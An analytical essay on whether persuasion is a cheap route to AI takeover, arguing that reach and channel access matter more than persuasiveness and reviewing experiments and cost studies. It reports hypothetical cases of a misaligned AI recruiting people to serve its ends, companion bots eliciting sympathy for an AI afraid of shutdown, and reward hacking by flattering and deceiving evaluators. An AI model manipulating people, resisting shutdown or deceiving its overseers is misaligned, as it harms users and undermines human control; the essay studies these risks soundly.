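# Where a Persuasive AI Gets Its Audience: Reach, Channel Access and Who Can Withdraw Them

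## The claim that persuasion needs no physical resources

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over human affairs and people can no longer take it back. In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment. Writers on AI safety have described several routes to takeover, including cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and a gradual handover of the economy to machines. Another route is persuasion. An AI that could change what people believe and do might get them to give it money, do physical work for it and use their authority on its behalf, and it would not need a weapon or laboratory of its own.

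The AI in these accounts is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to fall on behaviour.

### Models, products and persuasion

Most of the systems at issue are language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. A developer trains a model by using software to adjust a very large set of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Further training shapes how it answers. Running the finished model is called inference, and every reply uses some computing power. Deploying a model means making it available to users, inside a company or to the public. A company that deploys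 a model usually also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before each user's conversation, which it can change without retraining the model.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make a usable application. People talk to the system, so whoever runs the interface and the filter stands between the model and its listeners. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone can download, run and modify them without restriction.

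Persuasion is changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's judgement, for instance through false claims or guilt. Beth Barnes's 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion* gives the example of Replika, a companion app that misled users about its model's ability to grow and learn and made them feel guilty to keep them talking.

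With people, the line between honest persuasion and deception often depends on what the speaker intended, and researchers disagree about whether language models have intentions at all. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of deception by language models, describes a definition that avoids this problem by counting any output as deceptive if it is false or leads people to false beliefs, whatever the system intended. It also warns that a definition this broad risks giving up valuable analytical tools. The choice of definition matters little to the question of where an audience comes from, because an honest adviser and a fraud both need someone to listen.

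### The argument in premises

The case for persuasion as the cheap route is a reconstruction, put together from pieces that different writers supplied. It runs as follows.

1. Persuasion needs only language.
2. An AI produces language at almost no cost.
3. An AI persuades at least as well as people do.
4. People whom the AI has persuaded can supply the money, labour and authority that it lacks.

**Conclusion:** persuasion is the cheapest route to power for a misaligned AI.

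Much of the appeal comes from the first premise. Persuasion does not require the factories that a robot army needs, or the laboratory and government-controlled materials that a pathogen needs. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) adds that persuasion does not require a fully general intelligence and that most of the tools for it already exist in a weak form, so it might become possible before the other routes do.

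The second premise is plausible for the writing itself. Barnes cites estimates that workers paid by the Chinese Communist Party write about 500 million social media posts, roughly 0.5% of the total, and calls the job ripe for automation. Automation would save wages, but the posts would still have to appear on networks that somebody built and people were already reading.

On the third point, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that AI-generated content can be as effective as human-written content in experimental settings, and the argument requires only parity. The discussion that followed Kokotajlo's post illustrates the fourth with a very persuasive AI that gets people to do its bidding. The soldiers, engineers and financial managers would all be human, and from outside it would look as though one group of people were conquering the rest. Kokotajlo would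 still call it an AI takeover, because the people would be serving the AI's ends.

Grant all four. Now take a model that satisfies them and sits on its developer's servers the week before release. It may be more persuasive than any human being, and each sentence may cost a fraction of a cent, but apart from some testers nobody hears it. It gets no money and no labour. The conclusion therefore needs a fifth premise, which the list leaves out: **the AI has an audience and can keep it.**

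The second half of that premise is included because people hand over money and do work over weeks or years, while the effect of a single conversation may fade. Barnes points out that one conversation need not have a lasting effect if the person comes to trust the AI above other advisers and returns to it before the effect wears off. This makes persuasion easier, since each conversation can have a smaller effect, but the whole process then depends on the person still being able to reach the AI.

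A defender of the argument has two replies. One is that the fourth premise can supply the fifth, because people the AI has persuaded can lend it their accounts, airtime and contacts. This seems right once the AI has persuaded some people, but it must reach the first of them some other way, and even an AI that needs only one well-placed listener must be in contact with that person. The other reply is that every route to power needs access to something, so needing an audience does not by itself make persuasion more demanding than building factories. This is also fair, so the missing premise does not refute the argument. But nobody has yet counted what it takes to get an audience, and persuasion may or may not remain the least demanding route once that is included.

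TakeOverBench's web page *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that uses communication, social engineering and long-horizon planning to steer events. It claims that such scenarios become possible once AIs have a list of dangerous capabilities. This largely leaves out the need for an audience, although skill at social engineering might include some skill at finding people to talk to. Whether an AI has permission to send messages, and whether anyone reads them, depends on the companies and people around it, so testing what the model can do would not settle either question.

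### Who is listening in the early writings

Kokotajlo, Barnes and Christiano wrote or spoke about these risks between 2020 and 2023. None of them defends the whole four-premise argument, but each had to picture an AI in contact with people and assumed some source of that contact.

Kokotajlo lists six kinds of persuasion tools, most of them used by people. Two are speculative, namely drugs that make people suggestible and inputs that compel agreement, and he expects the latter to work on AIs rather than on humans. The other four come with an audience. Analysers help political campaigns and advertisers, who already have audiences, refine their propaganda. Feeders are the recommendation algorithms and search engines through which most people get their news. Coaches advise a human persuader during a conversation that the human has arranged. Chatbots come closest to an AI speaking for itself.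 He imagines chatbot products "with millions of daily users", tuned at first to hold people's attention and later retrained to persuade them of something. A company would have gathered that audience for commercial reasons before the persuasion started.

Only one passage in the post describes an AI that looks for its own audience. Kokotajlo imagines a self-spreading program that tricks people about as well as a human con artist can and grows as it acquires more computing power and data. He thought someone could build a crude version with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but left open whether it would work. The crude version would run from central servers, so even this case requires hardware.

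Overall, he expected persuasion tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them. He feared a gradual worsening of public reasoning more than mass delusion. The post's subtitle includes the phrase "AI takeover without AGI or agency" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), which he later called a mistake.

Barnes comes closest to stating the missing premise. Her essay starts by noting that canvassing and other political campaigning have small effects, and that evolution has presumably made people hard to manipulate in short exchanges with strangers. She then argues that persuasion is limited mainly by personalised interaction time. Friends and partners probably sway people far more than advertisements do, but nobody can afford to provide every voter with a charismatic friend. An AI could fill that role without being superhumanly persuasive if people spent enough time with it. Barnes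 expects the necessary hours of human attention to come from products that people choose to use, such as romantic companions, assistants, tutors and therapists.

Her benchmarks rest on the same assumption. A companion passes if, after some months of free use, a person has about an even chance of having bonded with it emotionally and being as open to its opinions as to those of a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner. An assistant passes if the person turns to it for advice ahead of human friends and lets it filter the news. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI systems capable of long-horizon strategic planning. She gave 15% to a stronger feat, winning the trust of someone who has been warned that the AI may be lying. She called the figures "very made-up".

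Barnes also expected such products to take several years to spread, so the danger applies only if AI progress is fairly slow. To train a persuasive system on live human reactions, she calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations, at a little over three dollars each. A developer with users gets similar conversations without paying anyone to take part.

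Her scenarios differ on whether the audience would last. In the pessimistic one, companies facing unwelcome regulation use their companion bots to make people feel sorry for an AI that is afraid of being modified or shut down. In the central one, governments ban personas that recruit people into cults, and the large ones get closed down, but small ones keep appearing and last for a while. She put the risk from persuasion, considered separately from the alignment problem, at perhaps a tenth of the risk from more standard alignment failures, though she also guessed that a quarter of those failures would involve society-wide persuasion.

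In his talk, Christiano starts from a world in which AI systems already have access. He assumes they are "extremely broadly deployed in the world" before anything goes wrong. They run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight a war if there were one. In this scenario, the systems take over through their collective control of infrastructure, and persuasion plays a small part. He brings it up when he describes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in training by corrupting the measurement instead of doing the task. His simplest example is a system that flatters and deceives the people who judge its work, who already pay attention to it because that is their job.

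Christiano also addresses withdrawal. In his view, while humans remain in charge, a single misbehaving system would achieve little, because other systems would oppose it or flag the problem, and a human would correct it. The danger he describes arises when many systems fail at once. He offers this as one plausible story, with a likelihood in the tens of percent, and his opening remarks make it conditional on people not deliberately changing how they deploy AI.

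So the three mostly get their listeners from deployment or from platforms and campaigns that people run. Since they wrote, the deployment has largely happened. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more. In some countries over half the population uses them, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%.

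One answer to the missing premise is therefore that deployment supplies the audience. The developer builds the product and pays for the data centres, and users start the conversations. A misaligned model inside such a product would have an audience from its first day without spending or stealing anything.

The other answer is that deployment gives an AI an audience that other people can take away. The developer that pays for the data centres can also rewrite the system prompt, add a filter or retire the model, and a social network can close an account. Barnes records an early case from China in 2017, when the chatbots XiaoBing and BabyQ went offline for modification because they had made negative remarks about the Communist Party. Open weights weaken this answer, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, but a downloaded model does not bring its former users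 with it. On either view, someone other than the AI has paid for the audience. The dispute is over whether that party, or a platform in between, would notice the problem and cut the connection before the AI had got what it needed from its audience.

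## Reach, channel access and persuasiveness told apart

The dispute over deployment is about an AI's access to people, which is separate from its skill at persuading them. Persuasion experiments make the two easy to confuse because the researchers pay someone to talk to a model and then measure how far that person's opinion moves. Outside the laboratory, someone has to find the listener first, and the listener may not return for a second conversation.

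**Persuasiveness** is how much one message or conversation influences a person who has received it. **Exposure** means that a person receives a message and pays attention to it, and **reach** is the number of different people exposed to an AI's messages in a given period. A **channel** is the product, account or platform through which the messages pass. **Channel access** is the technical ability and the permission to send messages through a channel, now and in future. The person starts the conversation in an inbound channel, such as a chatbot, while the AI makes the first contact in an outbound channel, such as e-mail or notifications.

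The unreleased model described earlier is very persuasive but has no reach. A weakly persuasive model with a billion users might move the average listener by only a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale. No user would notice the effect, and an experiment of ordinary size would miss it, but its total across all listeners could be very large. The model's reach on a given topic is still smaller than its user count. If one user in fifty ever asks about the topic, the model exposes 20 million people to its views on it.

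A harder case is a chatbot with 100 million users today whose developer may shut it down tomorrow. It has the same reach today as a chatbot with as many users that will run for years, but it has less channel access, because channel access includes being able to reach users in the future. How much this matters depends on the AI's goal. To affect a vote tomorrow morning, it needs only today's users, but to collect money or labour over a year, it needs them all year.

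Access can also exist without reach. Someone who sends a million e-mails into spam folders has used a channel and exposed nobody.

### Receiving a message before accepting it

Political scientists separated reception from persuasion when newspapers and television were the main channels. John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* describes opinion formation as a sequence he called Receive-Accept-Sample. A person first receives a message, which *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory, defines as being exposed to it and comprehending it. The person then accepts or rejects the message. Sampling comes last, when the person answers a survey question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, as lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare explain.

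Twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) wrote in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that he had taken the idea of two steps from earlier studies, including McGuire's of 1968. He still thought the core of the model was sound.

Dobrzynska and Blais (2005) write in *The RAS Model* that whether people receive a political message depends on the message's intensity and on their political awareness. Awareness also affects whether they accept it, because people resist an argument that conflicts with their outlook only if they know enough to notice the conflict. So the people easiest to reach with a political message tend to be well equipped to reject it, while many of those who would be easier to persuade don't receive it.

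A chatbot might change this, since people who never read political news may still use one for homework or cooking. But in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), the political scientists Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez expect most people to go on consuming little political news even when AI use is widespread, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve at scale. Their forecast rests largely on people's habits. An assistant that kept raising political subjects unasked might get around those habits, though it would also be easier to notice.

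People usually hear from the other side as well. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, proposed a version of the model with two opposing flows of messages, in which a persuader's success depends partly on who else has the person's attention.

### A formula for lasting effect

Adding time to Zaller's two steps gives a simple formula:

**lasting effect = people available × share exposed × effect per exposure × share of the effect that lasts**

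The people available are those the AI can contact through the channels it has access to. Its reach is the number of those people multiplied by the share exposed. Its persuasiveness is the effect per exposure, and the last factor is the share of that effect that remains on the day it matters.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 2% of them discuss a certain policy with it. The conversation moves them by 10 points on average, and 15% of that shift remains after ten months. Those 20,000 people are then still 1.5 points, on average, from where they would otherwise have been. Averaged over all million users, the lasting effect is 0.03 points.

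The factors multiply because each applies only to the result of the one before it. A conversation affects only the people who have it, and only an effect that has occurred can last. If any factor is zero, the total effect is therefore zero. Doubling the effect per exposure makes no difference if nobody is listening, and neither does a large audience if the effect has faded by the day that matters.

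The effect per exposure can also be negative. In a study described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. With repetition, those with an unfavourable view of scientific authority found the messages harder to understand and more tiring to read, and became less likely to support measures against climate change.

The formula is rough. It leaves out the price of exposure and the cost of running the model, and it counts everyone equally, although persuading one official may matter more than persuading many other people. It also treats the factors as independent, which is doubtful when people choose what they see. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) gives the example of Fox News, whose viewers might have voted differently from other people even without watching it. People who choose to ask a chatbot about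 politics may likewise be easier or harder to persuade than people who don't.

### How far one conversation moves a person

Until recently, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, found in a literature search that ended in May 2025. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. But results varied widely between studies, and the models tested, which ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, were all much less capable than today's.

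Most of the newer studies use conversations, which persuade people more than a single message does. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message that a model had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The message therefore had roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect, among readers who were paid to read it. Also in 2025, Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that dialogues with AI can shift voters' preferences.

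Neither result shows how AI compares with skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, since revised), using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated the stance again. A control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The median persuasive conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

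The researchers recruited skilled persuaders as well as ordinary crowd workers. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who had competed in a persuasion tournament. Another was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The last group consisted of canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

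| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters' gap comes from a comparison within the second experiment, while the AI's other leads come from pooling the first three experiments. Within the second experiment, the debaters trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching. Coaching therefore narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement of about one point was too small to rule out chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average.

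The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. So the researchers added a version of the AI limited to about 50 words and 92 seconds per reply, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. Conversations with the slowed AI lasted just as many turns but contained about 12 checkable claims instead of about 37.

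Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims closely predicted persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The experiment does not show why more claims persuade more. A long list may simply look like a strong case, or it may be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular reader.

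This makes persuasiveness harder to separate from channel access, because some of the AI's persuasiveness depended on what the channel allowed. A messaging service that limited the length and speed of replies would presumably remove much of the AI's lead over experts. The AI could still hold a great many conversations at once if someone supplied the computing power, which no team of debaters can do.

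### Points on a scale are not converts

An average shift of 10 points on a 0–100 scale does not mean that 10% of listeners changed sides. If ten people each move from 20 to 30, the average shift is 10 points and all ten still disagree. If one person moves from 0 to 100 and the other nine don't move, the average shift is also 10 points, but one person has changed sides.

Hackenburg and colleagues separately counted the participants who changed sides. Among those who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The 48% is a raw share, so it may include people who would have changed their answer anyway when asked again.

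Economists define the persuasion rate as the share of people who act because of a message, among those who received it and would not have acted otherwise. To estimate it from population figures, they divide the change in the share of people acting by the share who received the message, then by the share who would not have acted without it. Suppose 30% of a town would vote without prompting, leaflets reach half the residents, and turnout rises by 3.5 percentage points. Dividing 0.035 by 0.5 gives 0.07, and dividing that by 0.7, the share who would not otherwise have voted, gives a persuasion rate of 10%.

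The denominator of a persuasion rate is the number of people exposed to the message, so a wrong guess about exposure makes the estimate of persuasiveness wrong too. *Blameocracy* (2025) reports a persuasion rate of 0.94% for the effect of blame in political rhetoric on donations. This is a lower bound because it rests on a generous assumption about how many people the rhetoric could have reached. If it reached only a tenth as many, the same donations would imply a rate of about 9.45%. The outcome alone therefore isn't enough to separate a message's persuasiveness from its reach.

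What people tell a survey also differs from what they do. Zaller conceded in 2012 that his book had made too much of survey answers. He cited research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. An AI that needs money or labour needs people to act, so changing their survey answers would not be enough.

The fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated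 gave more. This is good evidence that the AI's advantage extends beyond changing opinions, although giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller decision than handing over savings or changing jobs.

### Exposure varies more than skill does

Hackenburg and colleagues write in their discussion that "superlative persuasive capability does not imply limitless reach". Platforms and messaging systems use authentication and verification to control who may send messages, so an AI instructed to persuade someone may be unable to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues expect these controls to tighten as AI improves. They add that a 14-minute text conversation is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part.

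They also state that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure, citing a 2025 essay by one of them, Ben Tappin, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Tappin argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more total effect than a very persuasive message with an ordinary audience.

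The experiments on AI fit this pattern. In the table above, frontier AI moved people by about 12.9 points, less than three times the 4.7 points for ordinary, untrained crowd workers. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds 1.6 points, and that tailoring arguments to the individual adds less than one.

Part of the reason is that someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale can move by at most 50 points, about four times the average shift AI now produces, while an audience can grow from ten people to a hundred million. However, the scale may not capture the differences that matter, since a person may answer 90 both when mildly convinced and when ready to hand over a house. The comparison of ranges therefore seems better supported for opinions than for actions that require a sacrifice, where nobody has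 tested how much further a more skilful AI could move people.

Research on vaccine content on Facebook shows how far exposure can outweigh persuasiveness. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) estimates how 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines affected the vaccination intentions of some 233 million American users. Allen and her co-authors had measured the effect of such content in experiments with 18,725 people. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false put viewers off vaccination more than unflagged links that raised doubts, such as a true story about a healthy person who died after vaccination, but far more people saw the unflagged links. With views included, the unflagged links lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 2.28 percentage points per user and the flagged ones by 0.05, a 46-fold difference, according to CIDRAP, an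 infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

The estimate multiplies effects from experiments by the number of views, so it assumes the formula above rather than testing it. It also concerns links that people scrolled past, and a long conversation may work differently. Still, in the estimate, the less persuasive content had a much larger total effect because of where it appeared and how many people were there.

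### Fading effects and repeated contact

Most persuasion wears off. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short partisan article or video can persist for up to a week. The effects of conversations with AI last longer. In the 2025 study of AI conversations, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

The 2026 team waited longer before following up. In September, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same stances again, a median of 10 months after their conversations. In that group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About 14% of the AI's effect remained, and its lead over the human persuaders was only 1.5 points. In the donation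 experiment, participants received a second pound about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave.

These figures make continued channel access more valuable, because the AI depends on the return visits that Barnes described. Suppose each conversation moves a person by *E* points and a share *s* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The total just after the *n*th conversation is *E*(1 + *s* + *s*² + … + *s*ⁿ⁻¹), which approaches *E*/(1 − *s*). With monthly conversations, 10 points per conversation and 40% surviving each month, the total would level off at just under 17 points. If the conversations stopped, it would start to fall within weeks.

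That calculation assumes each conversation works as well as the first, and the evidence for this is poor. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion*, a panel study with 2,588 participants, compared one message about climate change with three. A week after treatment, 83% of the effect remained in the group that got three messages and 32% in the group that got one. But repetition did not make the effect larger, and after eight weeks the two groups had converged, with 6–8% of individuals still persuaded. Baum and colleagues concluded that detecting a cumulative effect from repeated exposure to partisan media would require an unrealistic number of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversation with AI as a question for future research.

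On present evidence, repetition maintains an effect better than it enlarges it. If a developer withdrew a chatbot whose users had each moved by 13 points, most of that movement would probably be gone within a year, but anything the users had done in the meantime would remain. In the donation experiment, the AI's effect on giving was no longer detectable months later, but the charity had already received the first donations.

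## What it costs to find an audience from nothing

An AI with no product and no followers has to find its own audience, and so does a person who uses AI to persuade. Political campaigns face the same problem at every election, and what they pay for advertising, phone banks and door-to-door canvassing gives a first idea of what an audience costs a newcomer.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) worked out comparable prices for chatbots. They used Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it to argue that almost all research on AI persuasion had measured only acceptance. Researchers who measure only acceptance tacitly assume that finding listeners for a chatbot costs no more than finding viewers for a campaign advertisement. The team first compared the persuasive effects of chatbots and campaign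 advertisements in survey experiments, then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot and recorded the cost of each.

### Persuasion with the audience supplied

Both experiments recruited participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take surveys. In December 2024, 5,150 participants answered questions about whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some had first watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy. Others had chatted with Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had detailed instructions for persuading them. A control group had watched an unrelated video.

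The chat raised support for the policy by 15.5 percentage points, and the video raised it by 15.7. Five weeks later, 6.9 points of the chat's effect and 7.0 points of the video's remained. The chatbot told about half the people it talked to that it was an AI and the other half that it was a teacher in Texas, which made no detectable difference.

A three-minute video is longer than most campaign advertisements, so the second experiment, in March 2025, used advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It compared them with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on three issues, with 5,267 participants. The chatbot did a little better at turning people against a higher minimum wage (12.5 points versus 9.7), the advertisement did better on transgender people's use of restrooms (9.8 versus 6.0), and the two did about equally well on tuition. Over all three issues, the shares of people won over differed by a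 tenth of a point.

Newer models have since outperformed a campaign video. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. On the tuition question, the four models they compared with the video raised support by 20.3 points on average, against 13.5 for the video. This is consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI outperformed expert humans. But in all of these experiments, the researchers had paid for the audience in advance.

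### Three ways to recruit a listener

Chen's team began with an ordinary advertising campaign on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. For five days in February 2025, advertisements invited people to talk to a chatbot and offered nothing in return. The campaign cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. Of those, 650 clicked and 55 typed at least one message. Advertising cost about $0.31 per click and $3.63 per conversation. Running the model cost about $0.05 per conversation.

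In March, the team offered a $1 gift card for a conversation. The offer attracted 248 people, of whom 168 left an e-mail address to collect the money. Only 102 of the 248 sent a message, and 73 sent two or more. The 59% who typed nothing saw only the chatbot's opening line, which introduced the subject and contained no argument.

The third method was Prolific itself, where a conversation cost about $2.39, including the participant's payment, the website's fee and the computing.

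| Recruitment | Conversations | Cost per conversation | Cost per changed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement, $1 gift card | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is based on the assumption that 100 conversations leave five more people supporting the policy about a month later. This is slightly cautious, since an effect of 6.9 points remained on the tuition question in the first experiment, and 5 is closer to the average over three related questions. The team took the figure from the Prolific experiments and applied it to people recruited through Meta, though they noted that the Prolific users seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage. The paper calls each changed opinion a vote, although the experiments measured agreement with a policy.

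The cost in the gift-card row also depends on a generous definition of a conversation. If only the 73 people who sent at least two messages count, the cost rises to about $3.67 per person, nearly the same as in the campaign without payment.

### A million conversations

Suppose an AI, or someone using one, buys a million of these conversations at the price of the first Meta campaign. The advertising would cost about $3.6 million and the computing $50,000. At a rate of five changed opinions per hundred conversations, the campaign would change 50,000 opinions.

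Advertising makes up almost 99% of that bill and costs about 73 times as much as computing. An AI does produce language at almost no cost, as is usually argued, but language is a very small part of what this persuader has to pay for. If the model ran for free, the total would fall by little more than 1%.

Better recruitment would save far more. If everyone who clicked had stayed to talk, each conversation would have cost about 36 cents in total, and each changed opinion about $7. Advertisements are also persuasion, so a persuasive AI may be good at writing them, along with opening lines. Chen's team spent less than $200 on its first campaign, and a professional marketer with time to test variations could presumably do better. But the team suspects it helped that the advertisements came from a university, because people respond more readily to surveys from universities than from other sponsors.

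An advertiser who can afford a million conversations may still not find enough people to have them. At the rate of the first campaign, the advertiser would have to reach 264 million accounts, which is about the number of adults in the United States. The gift-card campaign did better, with 73 conversations of at least two messages from the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and change 57,000 opinions. Prolific has a much smaller audience, with around 110,000 active users in the United States, and conversations with all of them would change about 5,500 opinions.

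These projections also assume that the price stays the same as the campaign grows. That seems optimistic, since the people who respond first are likely to be those most willing to talk, and advertising gets more expensive as an election approaches.

An AI with no money would need its conversations to pay for themselves. Participants in the donation experiment described earlier had £1 to give away, which is less than the $2.39 that the cheapest conversation cost in Chen's trials. A fraudster could still make a profit by taking a large sum from very few people, because one victim in a thousand who lost $4,000 would cover the cost of all thousand conversations. Changing opinions on a large scale, however, would lose money on these figures.

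### The comparison with ordinary advertising

This study's most quoted result, that AI persuasion costs $48–74 per person and ordinary campaigning $100, depends almost entirely on one assumption about the video. The result makes AI look cheaper, though hard to scale.

The $100 is the price of persuading one person with a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. Participants in the experiment had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, so Chen's team expected a smaller effect in real life. The team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%, and the team used the 1% figure.

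The lasting effect then shrinks from 5 percentage points to 0.05, so 10,000 viewings change five opinions. Campaign practitioners put the price of 1,000 viewings at $50. Ten thousand therefore cost $500, or $100 for each changed opinion.

The team made no such reduction for the chatbot. It assumed that a conversation would work exactly as well with someone who had clicked on an advertisement as with a paid survey participant. The paper acknowledges both choices among its limitations. Both favour the chatbot, and the table below shows how much they affect the comparison by applying the same reduction to both methods and leaving the other numbers unchanged.

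| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video, per changed opinion | Chatbot, per changed opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $48–74 |
| 60% (highest expert estimate) | $1.70 | $80–123 |
| 14% (median expert estimate) | $7 | $341–526 |
| 1% (lowest expert estimate) | $100 | $4,780–7,360 |

The published comparison uses the bottom row for the video's price and the top row for the chatbot's. With the median expert's estimate, the video costs about $7 per changed opinion, and the chatbot costs seven to ten times as much even if none of its own effect is lost.

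One reason to treat the two differently is that someone typing replies to a chatbot is paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may be looking at something else. A conversation therefore probably keeps more of its effect outside the survey. The team also had reason to be pessimistic about the video, because campaigns often have minimal effects in real elections and experts tend to be overconfident when they estimate persuasion. The experts had also estimated the effect one day after viewing, while the calculation uses the effect after about a month.

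None of this fixes the comparison, because the chatbot's price already assumes that nothing is lost. Doubling the effect with a newer chatbot would lower its price to $24–37, still more than three times $7. The price of advertising also matters. In Google's own data, 1,000 viewings cost $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices the video would cost $5 to $16 per changed opinion even if only 1% of its effect survived. The $100 figure therefore depends on both the most pessimistic expert's estimate and the high advertising price.

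The video can also reach more people. YouTube estimates that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million people, which would cost $2.1 million at $50 per thousand. That campaign would change 21,000 opinions if 1% of the effect survives and 294,000 if 14% does. The million chatbot conversations would cost $3.7 million and change 50,000 opinions.

The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* with nearly the same numbers. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the published estimate as $48–75, compared with $100, which differs from the preprint by one dollar at the upper end. Hedrih reports 5,150 participants in the first experiment, matching the tables of the 2025 preprint, though the preprint's text gives 5,198. Since the $100 figure is unchanged, the 1% assumption was presumably kept after peer review.

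These numbers support the narrower finding that the operator of a chatbot without users has to pay to get conversations, that very few people accept the invitation, and that computing adds almost nothing to the cost. They do not support the broader claim that AI has made mass persuasion cheaper than advertising.

### Looking for effects outside experiments

AI could out-persuade experts in experiments and still change little outside them if attention is the main constraint. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, expects this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. He also cites the $48–75 estimate as a sign that persuasion has become very cheap, at least in theory. The recalculation above weakens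 that claim but supports his main argument.

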